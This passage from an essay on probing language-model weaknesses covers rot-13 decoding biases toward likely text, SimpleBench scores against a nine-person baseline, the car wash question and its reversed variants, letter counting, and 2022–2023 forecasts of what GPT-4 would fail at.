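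The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". Each coded message has exactly one correct decoding, so someone who knows the rule can decode it without considering how plausible the result sounds.

The reason to expect a model to behave differently comes from Bayes' rule:

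P(answer | code) ∝ P(code | answer) × P(answer)

The first term on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. If the model has learned the cipher perfectly, every wrong answer has a fit of zero, so the second term can't matter. But with even slight uncertainty about the cipher, a common wrong answer can score higher than a rare right one.

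Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is decoding the coded version of "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" In ordinary writing, "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" to end this sentence, but the model judges that "own" fits the code only 1% as well. The odds are then 10 to 1 in favour of "own", and the model will give the right answer, "owl", only about 9% of the time. If the model knows the cipher better, so that "own" fits only 0.01% as well, the odds reverse and it will be right about 91% of the time. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models literally do this calculation, but it shows why the preference for likely text should weaken as a model improves and disappear only when its grasp of the task is perfect.

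#### The cipher experiment

McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site. They made a less likely version of each by replacing some words with improbable ones of the same length, and a very unlikely version by shuffling most of the resulting words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They encoded the sentences in rot-13 and asked GPT-4 to decode them at temperature zero. It decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

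The theory also predicts which mistakes a model will make. In a separate test, the researchers changed one word of each news sentence to a similar but implausible one. GPT-4 gave the original, plausible word more often than the correct, implausible one. It changed "owl" to "own", and a plan to collaborate with "otters" to one with "others". A critic could not have predicted these answers from only a list of the prompts that GPT-4 failed.

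A second prediction was that models would do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages encoded with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. Shifts of one, three and 13 are the most common in online text, and GPT-4 scored below 3% on all the others. Contrary to the prediction, GPT-4 did worse on a shift of 13 than on shifts of one and three, even though 13 is by far the most common in the web text that McCoy and colleagues examined. They suggest that OpenAI's training text may have contained a different mix of shifts.

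Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% when it was an unlikely one. It sorted words into alphabetical order 80% of the time but into reverse alphabetical order only 32% of the time. The theory predicts no such difference for sorting numbers, because people write about ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending.

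McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that the models can't do them. This narrower claim avoids much of the trouble Taelin had with the A::B puzzle, because a comparison only requires the tester to use the same prompt for both kinds of question. When the researchers had GPT-4 decode messages step by step, its accuracy rose considerably, but it still did better on likely sentences than on unlikely ones.

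### The retest on o1

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was a good test of the theory because OpenAI had trained it both to predict text and to reason. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of their experiments on the preview version. On the cipher, the model decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely.

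Accuracy therefore rose a great deal. Whether the predicted difference shrank depends on how one measures it:

| Decoding rot-13 | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Likely sentences correct | 51% | 92% |
| Unlikely sentences correct | 13% | 47% |
| Difference | 38 points | 45 points |
| Successes on likely sentences for each success on an unlikely one | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Errors on unlikely sentences for each error on a likely one | 1.8 | 6.6 |

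The difference in percentage points is about the same for both models, since a change from 38 to 45 could easily be due to chance with about 100 sentences of each kind. The ratio of successes fell by half, while the ratio of errors more than tripled. Someone could therefore cite the first ratio to argue that o1 had overcome the problem, or the second to argue that the problem had got worse. To prevent this, anyone forecasting that a gap will persist has to specify the measure in advance.

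On any of these measures, o1 still did much better on likely sentences than on unlikely ones. Unlikely sentences accounted for 87% of its errors, compared with 64% of GPT-4's. Retesting o1 on GPT-4's failures would have missed this pattern. For every 100 sentences of each kind, GPT-4 failed 136 in total and o1 failed 61. Even if GPT-4 had also failed every sentence that o1 failed, only 45% of GPT-4's failures would have persisted. A prediction that most of them would persist would have been wrong, although o1 was making the kind of mistake that the theory predicted.

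The prediction about rare tasks held up less well. On the original tests, o1 did about as well on the rare version of each task as on the common one. But it got nearly everything right on some tasks, so there was little room for a difference. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. When all the words to be sorted began with "i", o1 again did better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. It also did better with a shift of 13 than a shift of 12 when the messages were less likely.

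They also recorded how many tokens o1 used while reasoning, which OpenAI reports even though it hides the reasoning itself. Given a list of words, o1 was almost equally accurate at joining up their first letters (100%) and their second letters (99.9%), but it used far more tokens for the second letters. Token counts can therefore reveal a difficulty that no longer affects the score, but on three of the five pairs of tasks o1 used almost the same number of tokens for both versions.

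McCoy and colleagues kept the same prediction when they made the tasks harder. If o1 had made just as many mistakes on the common versions of the harder tasks as on the rare ones, the result would have counted against their prediction. Their change therefore differs from Taelin's move from seven symbols to 12, which can look like changing the standard after a model has met it.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

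Later tests of the same ciphers are less thorough. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes an example from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a few months before o1. Asked to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of three, GPT-4o described the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe". The correct answer is "rakibo zlmqwe", which is gibberish. GPT-4o got the second word right and replaced the first with a real English word that starts with the same two letters. One example can't show how often this happens, but the theory predicts this sort of mistake.

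*Strategy-Induct* (2026) presents a method for getting models to write better instructions for a task, and tests it on ciphers with different shifts. The new instructions helped most on the less common shifts, possibly because they covered what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. They also helped some weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini on its lowest setting. So rare shifts still caused extra trouble for some models, but good instructions could reduce it.

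None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. Those models probably decode short messages almost perfectly, whatever the shift, and many can write a program to do it. To detect any remaining bias toward likely text, testers would need to use longer messages, prevent the models from running code, or count reasoning tokens.

### Why a predicted pattern tests more than a list

Both programmes attributed failures to training, but their predictions differed. For the prize tasks, the prediction was that scores would fall, or at least stay low, as models grew. Any improvement in reading instructions could make that prediction wrong, and on most tasks it did. McCoy and colleagues predicted a difference between two scores on closely matched questions. A general improvement raises both scores, so the difference can remain.

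McCoy and colleagues also made their prediction before they had the data, whereas McKenzie and colleagues worked out the causes of the failures in the winning tasks largely from the results. McCoy and colleagues didn't need the details of GPT-4 that Marcus had complained of lacking, only the knowledge that it was trained mostly to predict text. Marcus did not link his own six classes of failure to a cause as specifically.

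The two programmes overlap on Memo Trap. "Fonder" is a far more likely ending than "heavy", so *Embers* would predict that models find the item hard. Memo Trap was the only winning task that GPT-4 clearly still failed. The prize version has no matching item in which the familiar ending is correct, so it can't show how much of the failure comes from the likely ending. Adding one would allow the kind of comparison that McCoy and colleagues used.

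A pattern of errors is also a limited test because it can't be seen when a model gets everything right. McCoy and colleagues say that a perfect score in some settings wouldn't count against their theory. That is reasonable, since the theory implies that the difference in accuracy between likely and unlikely answers should vanish once a model has fully mastered a task. But it means that only a model that still makes plenty of mistakes, and makes them equally often on likely and unlikely answers, can refute the theory. If models stop making mistakes on every task of this kind, the prediction will no longer matter in practice, even though it will not have been refuted.

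The pattern is also limited evidence that language models lack understanding, because McCoy and colleagues didn't give their tasks to people. They suspect that people would also read "owl" as "own" in a sentence about building a bridge. But they expect people to be less affected by likelihood overall, because a person who has learned one shift cipher can usually apply the same method to another. The results show that likely answers are easier for language models, but not that models differ from people in this way.

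## Everyday trick questions in SimpleBench and the car wash test

Trick questions need human test-takers, because a wrong answer makes a model "look dumb" only if ordinary people get the question right. McCoy and colleagues didn't need them because they compared a model's answers on one kind of sentence with its answers on another.

Two tests of this kind became well known between 2024 and 2026. SimpleBench has more than 200 questions, and its makers keep nearly all of them private. The car wash test is a single question that spread across social media in February 2026, so any model trained since then has probably seen it.

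### SimpleBench and its rising scores

The SimpleBench team released its test in October 2024. The project page, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, lists three kinds of question: reasoning about space and time, social intelligence, and trick questions, which it calls "linguistic adversarial robustness". None requires more than high-school knowledge.

Only ten SimpleBench questions are public, collected in *Simple Bench Public*. In the first, Beth puts four ice cubes in a frying pan in the first minute, five in the second, some more in the third and none in the fourth. She adds an average of five a minute while the pan is frying an egg, and the reader has to say how many whole cubes are in the pan after the third minute. The right answer is zero, because a pan hot enough to fry an egg melts the ice. Arithmetic alone gives 11 cubes added in the third minute and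 20 in total.

According to the *SimpleBench* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the benchmark has 213 questions with six options each. The team runs every model five times, usually at a temperature of 0.7, and reports the average. Averaging removes much of the randomness from sampling. If a model had a 50% chance of being right on each of a third of the questions, its score would typically vary by about two points from run to run, but the average of five runs would vary by only about 0.9.

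SimpleBench's standard prompt tells the model to think step by step and includes the line "you always pick the most realistic answer", which already hints that the obvious calculation may be wrong. The team also tried a prompt written specifically for the test, but it helped only slightly. On Taelin's A::B puzzle, by contrast, better prompts raised the same models' scores from about 10% to over 90%.

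| Model | SimpleBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 17.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.1% |
| o1-preview | 41.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| *Nine people* | *83.7%* |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

Guessing would give 16.7%, so GPT-4o did barely better than chance. o1-preview had the best score when the test came out. Doroshenko records that Fable 5 later took the lead from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 79.6%. The top two scores come from a copy of the leaderboard made on 8 September 2026 and described in *SimpleBench* (2026) by the browser company Tabbit. These two newer scores contradict the introduction on SimpleBench's own page, which still lists Fable 5 as the top model and states that people beat every model tested.

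SimpleBench is close to the list that the 2023 request called for, because the team wrote it about nine months before GPT-5 came out. GPT-4 Turbo failed 74.9% of the questions and GPT-5 failed 43.3%. If GPT-5 failed only questions that GPT-4 Turbo had also failed, 58% of the older model's failures persisted. If GPT-5 failed every question that GPT-4 Turbo had passed, 24% persisted. The true figure is probably nearer the top of this range, since weaker models usually fail the questions that stronger models fail. A critic who had offered these questions to the LessWrong contributor might therefore have won narrowly with GPT-5, but would have lost with Fable 5.1, for which the same calculation gives a persistence of at most 18%.

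### How much a baseline from nine people supports

The 83.7% human baseline comes from nine native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics. According to Tabbit, each answered 25 questions drawn at random. That makes 225 answers to 213 questions, an average of about one per question, which is too few to show which questions people find hard or which have a doubtful answer key.

Nine people's scores are also too few to establish a difference of three points. On 25 questions, the score of a person who gets 83.7% right on average will vary by about seven points through luck alone, and people also differ in ability. If the nine scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% range for the average of all such people would be about 76% to 91%, which includes the scores of Gemini 3 Pro, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The evidence shows that the best models of 2024 were far below ordinary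 people on these questions and that the best models of 2026 are at about the same level, but not which model reached that level first. About 45 people would have been enough to detect a gap of three points. The team acknowledged in its report that it lacked the money to recruit enough volunteers for a robust average.

A baseline can also mislead because of how the testers mark people's answers. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines a claim that language models lag behind people in understanding very simple statements, and argues that the earlier work overestimated people and underestimated the models. Both people and weaker models had the most trouble where a statement invited a reasonable inference beyond its literal meaning. Trick questions depend on such inferences, so their makers need to know how people read the questions.

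### The car wash question

In the car wash test, a model must say whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a social media post dated 15 February 2026 as the original. In that post, all four chat assistants recommended walking.

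Four days later Opper, a company that gives software developers access to many models through one service, published a larger test in Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Opper gave each model the bare question, made it choose between "drive" and "walk", and asked for its reasoning. On a single run, 11 of the 53 models chose to drive. Opper then ran every model ten more times. Five were right all ten times (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4), 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right.

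The reruns changed the verdict on several models. GLM-4.7 failed the single run but passed six of the ten reruns. Perplexity's Sonar passed the single run by arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In all ten reruns it made the same argument but chose to walk. Ten runs still leave considerable doubt, since a model that is right 90% of the time would pass all ten about a third of the time.

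OpenAI's results also got worse with newer models. GPT-5 was right in seven of ten runs, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. A critic who tested only GPT-5.2 could have claimed that no OpenAI model had yet answered the question correctly.

#### What 10,000 people chose

Opper also had the polling service Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive. With a sample that large, the sampling error is less than one percentage point either way, but it is less clear how carefully people read the question. If everyone who paid attention chose to drive and the rest answered at random, then 57% of respondents answered at random. That seems too many, so some people probably did read the question and choose to walk.

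Wunderlich notes that GPT-5, which was right in seven of ten runs, is about as reliable as the average person. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a model that scores 70% changes its answer from one run to the next, whereas most people would presumably give the same answer if asked again a minute later. The human figure of 71.5% therefore mostly reflects how many people see the catch, rather than how consistent each person is.

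Li and colleagues found a much higher human score on similar questions. Their trained raters, paid $35 an hour, noticed the hidden requirement 96.5% of the time. But the researchers kept only questions on which at least four of five raters agreed, which raises the score. The human baseline for this kind of question could be anywhere from about 70% for hurried strangers to about 95% for paid raters on selected questions, so a tester has to decide in advance which kind of person the model should match.

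### Whether the question leaves too much out

One possible defense of the models is that the question doesn't specify where the car is. Someone whose car is already at the car wash, or who only wants to check the queue, should walk. Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have answered as if the car were already there, since it suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through.

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested whether missing information caused the failure, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 runs for each version of the prompt. The model never answered the bare question correctly. Adding a profile of the user that included the car's model, its location and the fact that it was parked raised the score to 30%. Instead telling the model to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised it to 85%. Ambiguity may therefore explain part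 of the failure, but the model usually answered wrongly even when the prompt said where the car was.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports, however, that this instruction often failed inside longer prompts. It got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the right answer in all 100 runs when used alone. It was then placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, and it worked in none of 20 runs with one and six of 20 with the other. In four of those six, the model never mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash.

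The models seem to know the relevant facts. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but include plenty of numbers to calculate with, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or using a lighter 50 metres under water. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to produce a plan only 54.8% of the time. GLM-5.1 noticed the impossibility but went along with the request anyway on 44% of the items. When asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, models could usually state it.

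These percentages don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues say they designed the set to find weaknesses. They had a strong model attempt each draft, rewrote the ones that were too easy and kept the ones that exposed a failure. Every item is also a trap, so a model that objected to every request would get a perfect score.

### Versions where walking is right

A model that always says "drive" passes the car wash test without thinking about the car. To detect this, Li and colleagues paired each question with a version in which the hidden requirement no longer applies. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card should walk. If p₁ is how often a model chooses to drive when the car is needed and p₀ is how often it does so when the car isn't needed, its *selectivity* is

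S = p₁ − p₀

A perfect model scores 1. A model that always drives scores 0, and so does one that always walks.

The researchers first measured how likely seven models with public weights were to choose walking or driving, varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that understood that the car must be at the car wash would prefer driving at every distance. Instead, the models' preference for walking declined with distance along almost the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop. Needing the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving. In the six models that failed, this shift was too small to outweigh the short distance, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

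The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but for a poor reason, which was that its preference for walking was weak to begin with. Even for coffee 10 metres away, it rated walking only about 2.5 times as likely as driving, so when the car wash shifted the odds by a factor of about 12, driving became roughly five times as likely as walking. In Opper's test, the same model chose to drive only once in ten runs. Opper let models write out reasons, while Li and colleagues measured the preference directly, so the result for even a single model can depend on the test format.

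Li and colleagues then wrote 100 new pairs, usually differing by a word or two, such as "couch" and "lamp" in a question about moving something. They recorded a hash of each batch of pairs before collecting any model's answers to it, a precaution similar to the one Taelin's entrants took with their prompts. These are some of the results from July 2026:

| | Chose the cautious option when needed | Chose it when not needed | Selectivity |
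|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

Claude Opus 4.6, which had passed Opper's test ten times out of ten, ranks first of the ten models on the ordinary questions but only fourth on selectivity. It never missed a requirement that applied, but on 19 of the 100 pairs it usually also acted on a requirement that didn't apply.

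The original weakness also remained. On questions where something has to be at the destination, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% or more for other kinds of hidden requirement. When the task was to get new tyres put on a car at a shop across the street, they chose to drive only 46% of the time.

Pairing questions with reversed versions also casts doubt on apparent fixes. Wu and colleagues report that adding a short instruction greatly reduces failures on their set, where every item is a trap. Li and colleagues tried three such instructions on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable, made DeepSeek R1 choose the cautious option 31 percentage points more often when it was unnecessary. Its score on the ordinary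 questions hardly changed, so a test without reversed versions would have missed this change.

Reversed questions need careful marking. When Li and colleagues gave an automatic grader a description of the hidden requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to these questions as wrong.

### Results on later models

In May 2026, the blogger chorrocks tried the question in a dozen companies' chat products, usually once per setting (*The Carwash Test, Part II*). The blogger worded it slightly differently, stating only that the car is dirty and the car wash is 100 feet away. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. With reasoning on, all of OpenAI's models passed except GPT-5.4. Three Claude models were tested in the mode that adjusts reasoning length automatically, and all passed. Mistral's new default model failed in every mode, although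 its predecessor had been right in two out of three.

The identical answers suggest that the four OpenAI models share some training or some part of the product, so they shouldn't count as four independent failures. One run per setting is too little to establish most of the other differences.

None of these studies covers the Claude Fable or GPT-6 models. These models' SimpleBench scores suggest that they fall for far fewer tricks than the models of early 2026, but a correct answer to the car wash question would now be weak evidence of that.

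### How a famous failure stops being evidence

Opper published its results four days after the original post. The 53 models had almost certainly finished training before the question became famous, so the five that always passed hadn't learned the answer from discussion of it. Nobody can repeat that test on a newer model, because many web pages, including Opper's, now discuss the question, and nearly all explain why one should drive. A model trained on them may repeat the answer without working it out.

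A developer can also try to fix a specific failure by writing examples of it, with good answers, and training the model on them. The model may learn to check whether the car is where it needs to be, or only what to say about car washes. Outsiders can't distinguish the result from ordinary contamination. chorrocks couldn't tell whether Claude passed because of better judgement or exposure to the question.

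Recognising the trick is different, because a model can do it on a question it has never seen. It learns that a suspiciously easy question probably has a catch. This can be a real improvement, but it can also backfire. In April 2026 chorrocks saw DeepSeek's R1 work out that the car had to be at the car wash, then treat the question as a riddle and answer "walk". By May DeepSeek had updated the model, which still treated the question as a riddle but now answered correctly. It is not known whether DeepSeek aimed the update at this question.

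#### The letters in "strawberry"

The best-documented case is the older question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) already called it a classic. Most models answered two, while o1-preview correctly answered three after about 22 seconds of reasoning. GPT-4 could also get it right if the user first had it list the letters.

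Researchers soon moved from the single word "strawberry" to larger samples. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) tested models on 500 randomly drawn words and found that both open and commercial models had trouble with simple counting. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) covered 7,790 words, and GPT-4o failed on a significant share of them. The failure was general, so a model that had learned only the answer for "strawberry" would still have failed on other words.

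The cause is less clear. The *Primer* attributes the errors to tokens, since a model receives a number for each chunk of text and never sees the letters. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) instead suggests that the difficulty is in the counting itself, because most errors involved letters that appear more than once in a word, and how common a word or token was made no difference. It also suggests that models may tend to answer zero or one because those answers are right for most letters in most words.

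By November 2025, the leading models answered the original "strawberry" question correctly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still answered incorrectly after small changes, such as misspelling "strawberry" with an extra r or using made-up words. The paper also presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had explicitly trained models on the question.

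This is the pattern to expect from a targeted fix, but it doesn't prove there was one. The examples were selected from "a few attempts" to trip up the models, with no count of the attempts that didn't work. A model that had become fairly good at counting letters in general would also get the famous word right and some unusual ones wrong.

#### Whether wrong answers can teach right ones

The LessWrong reader said that pages about failures mostly repeat the wrong answers, which is a somewhat persuasive point about a raw log like the one Marcus and Davis published. A model that learned to continue such a log might even become more likely to reproduce GPT-3's errors.

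The point is much weaker for a failure that becomes famous. People share these questions because the model's answer is funny, and readers need the right answer to get the joke, so the post or its comments usually give it. The ten public SimpleBench questions come with an answer key. Developers who set out to fix a failure can also write their own answers instead of relying on the web. A model can even learn to treat car wash questions as likely tricks from pages that only make fun of the wrong answer.

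### Checking for a targeted fix

The simplest check is to reword the question, and Alexander used a form of this on Marcus's prompts. Rewording catches a model that has memorised the exact wording, but not one that has learned to answer "drive" whenever a question mentions a car wash. A better check changes the question so that the memorised answer is wrong. A model that has only memorised that "strawberry" contains three r's will still say three when the word has an extra r, and one that has learned to answer "drive" will say so even when the trip is to buy a gift card.

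These versions can be harder than the original for reasons unrelated to memory. Misspelled words, for example, are unusual text, and people stumble over them too. To account for this, Li and colleagues had people answer both versions of every question and dropped pairs on which those people didn't clearly agree.

For a more direct comparison, a tester could write new questions from the same class of failure and keep those that an older model fails as reliably as it fails the famous one. If a newer model passes the famous question and 90% of the new ones, there is no need to suspect a special fix. If it passes only 30% of the new ones, a fix becomes more plausible, but the model would have had a 30% chance of passing the famous question without one. Using several famous questions makes the comparison much stronger. If a model passes three unrelated ones but only 30% of equally hard new questions,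 the chance of it passing all three without special training is about 3%.

Held-out items prevent the problem rather than detect it. Kelly and colleagues started from failures that people had shared on social media, identified the simple skills involved, and wrote new prompts for each. They kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five current models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They have published only about a fifth of the final set. A model must also pass all four related prompts in a family, which makes it hard to pass by knowing one answer.

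Because most SimpleBench questions are private, outsiders can inspect the answer keys for only ten of them, so they can't tell whether Fable 5.1's remaining errors are mistakes by the model or by the question writers. Keeping the questions private also doesn't fully prevent developers from training on them. A developer could store the questions that testers send to its servers, although it would have to find them among a vast number of other requests and work out the answers itself.

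## Forecasts and bets on what later models will still get wrong

From 2022 on, several people predicted what future language and image models would or wouldn't be able to do, some giving probabilities and some staking money. Settling the predictions often proved harder than making them.

### The least impressive thing GPT-4 wouldn't do

In August 2022, about seven months before GPT-4 came out, a LessWrong contributor posted the question *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do* (2022). Readers replied with dozens of guesses, and in 2023 some of them came back to try the tasks on GPT-4 or on Microsoft's Bing chat, which ran on a version of GPT-4.

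| Task | Forecast that GPT-4 would fail | What readers found |
|---|---|---|
| Give today's date | 90%, soon cut to 80% | It gave the date |
| Play an unfamiliar board game, about as complex as chess, as well as an average beginner | About 90% | Nobody reported a full test |
| Recognise a picture made of typed characters | About 85% | Right very roughly 20% of the time |
| Write limericks that reliably rhyme and scan | 80% | Good, but not reliable |
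| Reverse a short string of text | 65% | Mostly right |
| Count how often a word occurs, beyond single digits | Over 60% | Right on a count of five |
| Multiply five-digit numbers | None given | Wrong at first, right with a detailed prompt |

Two forecasters conceded. One had predicted that GPT-4 wouldn't be able to give the date. It could, because OpenAI includes the date in the text that the model receives before the user's question. Another reader had made the same prediction but added in advance that a fix of this kind would be "totally uninteresting", so the outcome arguably didn't refute that forecast.

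The forecaster on string reversal also conceded, perhaps too readily. The forecast, as revised just before GPT-4's release, was that the model couldn't *consistently* reverse strings of about 100 characters. GPT-4 reversed a 76-character sentence, but Bing made two mistakes when a reader tried the same sentence on it. In another test, Bing turned a backwards string into "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", a very predictable sentence. McCoy and colleagues later found that GPT-4 reversed lists of words far better when the result was a likely sentence.

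Readers never fairly tested the word-counting forecast. They asked GPT-4 how many times "all" occurs in a sentence about lice and mice, and it answered correctly, but the forecaster had explicitly exempted single-digit counts. A sentence with 15 occurrences would have settled the question quickly.

The forecaster had said that GPT-4 would fail at multiplication even if it wrote out its reasoning. When a reader asked it to work out 12345 × 13579 step by step, it didn't get the right answer (167,632,755). Another reader got the right answer from GPT-4 using three messages. GPT-4 first multiplied each digit of one number by the whole of the other, then checked its results and added the zeros, and then summed them one at a time. This result counts against the forecast, but it is only one product, and a person supplied the procedure, as in the winning A::B prompts.

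The forecasts about pictures and limericks depend on words that nobody had defined. One model recognised 20% of the pictures, mostly the simplest ones, and it is unclear whether that makes it "able" to recognise them. The person who reported the result called it better than predicted but far from perfect. The limerick forecaster liked the one Bing wrote about an animal climbing a skyscraper, but tried some more, decided that they didn't scan "reliably", and recorded a win. The forecaster may well have been right, but was judging their own forecast.

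Some predictions could not be settled. One reader predicted that GPT-4 couldn't write semi-convincingly from the viewpoint of a non-mainstream ideology, and another asked which ideologies counted. A third gave a 95% probability to a set of claims about AI research, including that a researcher would judge every one of GPT-4's suggestions for getting more computing power hopeless. When someone objected to "every", the forecaster changed all the absolute claims to mean 99.5% of cases. Because that allows one good idea in 200, a researcher would have to judge hundreds of suggestions to test it.

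#### Learning a new game

The board game forecast was the most ambitious in the thread. Its author would explain the rules of an unfamiliar game in text, and GPT-4 would have to play as well as an average person learning it the same way. Readers mostly tried easier substitutes. One reader proposed a version of chess in which a pawn can advance up to six squares on its first move, and gave 70% odds that GPT-4 couldn't say anything both specific and plausible about the strategy, which is a much easier task than playing. Bing's answer, that a pawn with no enemy pawns in its way could quickly become a queen, was close to one that the reader had listed in advance as a success.

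GPT-4 did worse on a simpler game. Four pebbles lie on a 2 × 2 grid, each player in turn removes one pebble or two neighbouring ones, and whoever takes the last pebble wins. GPT-4 said that the first player can force a win, but it is the second player who can. If the first player takes one pebble, the second takes the one diagonally opposite, which leaves two pebbles that aren't neighbours. If the first player takes two, the second takes the other two. A reader later said that GPT-4 "solves it fine now" and pasted in a confident solution, which again had the first player winning. Another reader had to point out the mistake. When forecasts are settled informally, a fluent wrong answer can pass for a success if the person marking it hasn't worked out the right one.

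#### The same tasks for later models

The replies cover models only up to GPT-4, so evidence about newer ones has to come from elsewhere. Whether newer models can multiply depends on what they are allowed to use. In July 2025, Alexander (2025) wrote in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that models could multiply two-digit numbers "in their head" but not three-digit ones. If so, the 2022 guess still held for answers given without any working. A chatbot that can run code can find the exact product, reverse a string or count how often a word appears, but the forecasters on multiplication and reversal had both excluded running code.

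The evidence from games is less clear. The blog post *Chatbot still can't handle tic tac toe* (2025) reported a failure at the game, but readers got better results, though one objected that the better results took repeated prompting. *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026) describes a conversation with an OpenAI model about a chess variant in which players only had to remember that knights and bishops had swapped moves. The model's reply promised "mind-bending tactics", which shows a real misunderstanding, but a single conversation, possibly with an older model, can't settle a 90% forecast about the playing strength of 2026 models.

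#### Which forecasts were worth making

One reader liked the multiplication guess best because it was unimpressive and still close to 50–50. There is a trade-off here. A forecaster who is nearly certain that a model will fail learns a lot if it succeeds, but almost nothing in the far more likely case that it fails. The average information from a yes-or-no forecast with probability p, in bits, is

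H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The expected information from a yes-or-no test is 1 bit when the predicted outcome has a 50% chance, and about 0.2 bits when it has a 97% chance. One forecaster gave a 97% chance that GPT-4 would fail to solve a maze drawn in typed characters. A good list for testing a successor therefore needs items that the two sides disagree about, not only the predictions the critic is surest of.

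Such items are hard to find because human intuitions about difficulty are a poor guide. *GPT-4 prediction* notes that GPT-3 learned to translate well at a smaller scale than it needed for simple arithmetic. It considers answering the LessWrong question with Morse code, which no earlier GPT could handle. Developers can also change the order in which skills emerge by training on a particular one. In a similar thread, *What will GPT-4 be incapable of*, someone lost confidence in a guess about multiplication because a computer can generate unlimited correct examples to train on.

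### Marcus's offer

In the June 2022 reply to Alexander that listed his six classes of failure, Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting GPT-4. The offer held only if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and GPT-4 was basically the same architecture with more data. He left the other terms to be negotiated.

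As worded, the offer would have been very hard to settle. OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's design, so nobody outside the company could confirm the condition about architecture. The offer also didn't define "lots". Suppose two people can try 200 prompts in a day. A model that fails half of them produces 100 failures. One that fails 5% still produces ten, which most people would probably call lots, so Marcus could have won even after a tenfold improvement.

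He more or less acknowledged this, writing that there might be fewer glaring errors per attempt and that making GPT-4 fail might take three paragraphs instead of one. He was arguing that the model would still be unreliable. Ten failures in a day may be enough to show that, but they don't show whether GPT-4 had improved.

Marcus's later wager with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has firmer terms. It lists ten tasks for AI to manage by the end of 2027 and leaves the verdict to judges. Ordinary adults can do four of the tasks, such as following the plot twists of a film they haven't seen before. Two need expert ability, and four are at the limit of what the best people can do. The two sides left out physical tasks so that the result wouldn't depend on robots. "Follow a plot" is still vague, but they have agreed beforehand on who will interpret it.

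### Eight grids of coloured stones

Jessica Taylor, who collects AI forecasts every year, included her own forecast in *2023 in AI predictions*. She had asked a model for a sequence of 20 words in which exactly two words appear twice in a row and exactly two appear three times in a row. She wouldn't be surprised if a model solved this exact prompt by July 2025, but she expected that models would still fail at some similar task that is easy for people.

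The alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried it on GPT-4, which produced letters instead of words, then 18 words, and got there after he had pointed out both problems. He then looked for something harder and found a grid puzzle that GPT-4 failed. The solver must fill a 4 × 4 grid with letters so that one row and one column each contain a single letter four times, a second column has the same letter three times, and every other row and column has four different letters. A person can find a solution in a few minutes:

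| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | X | X |
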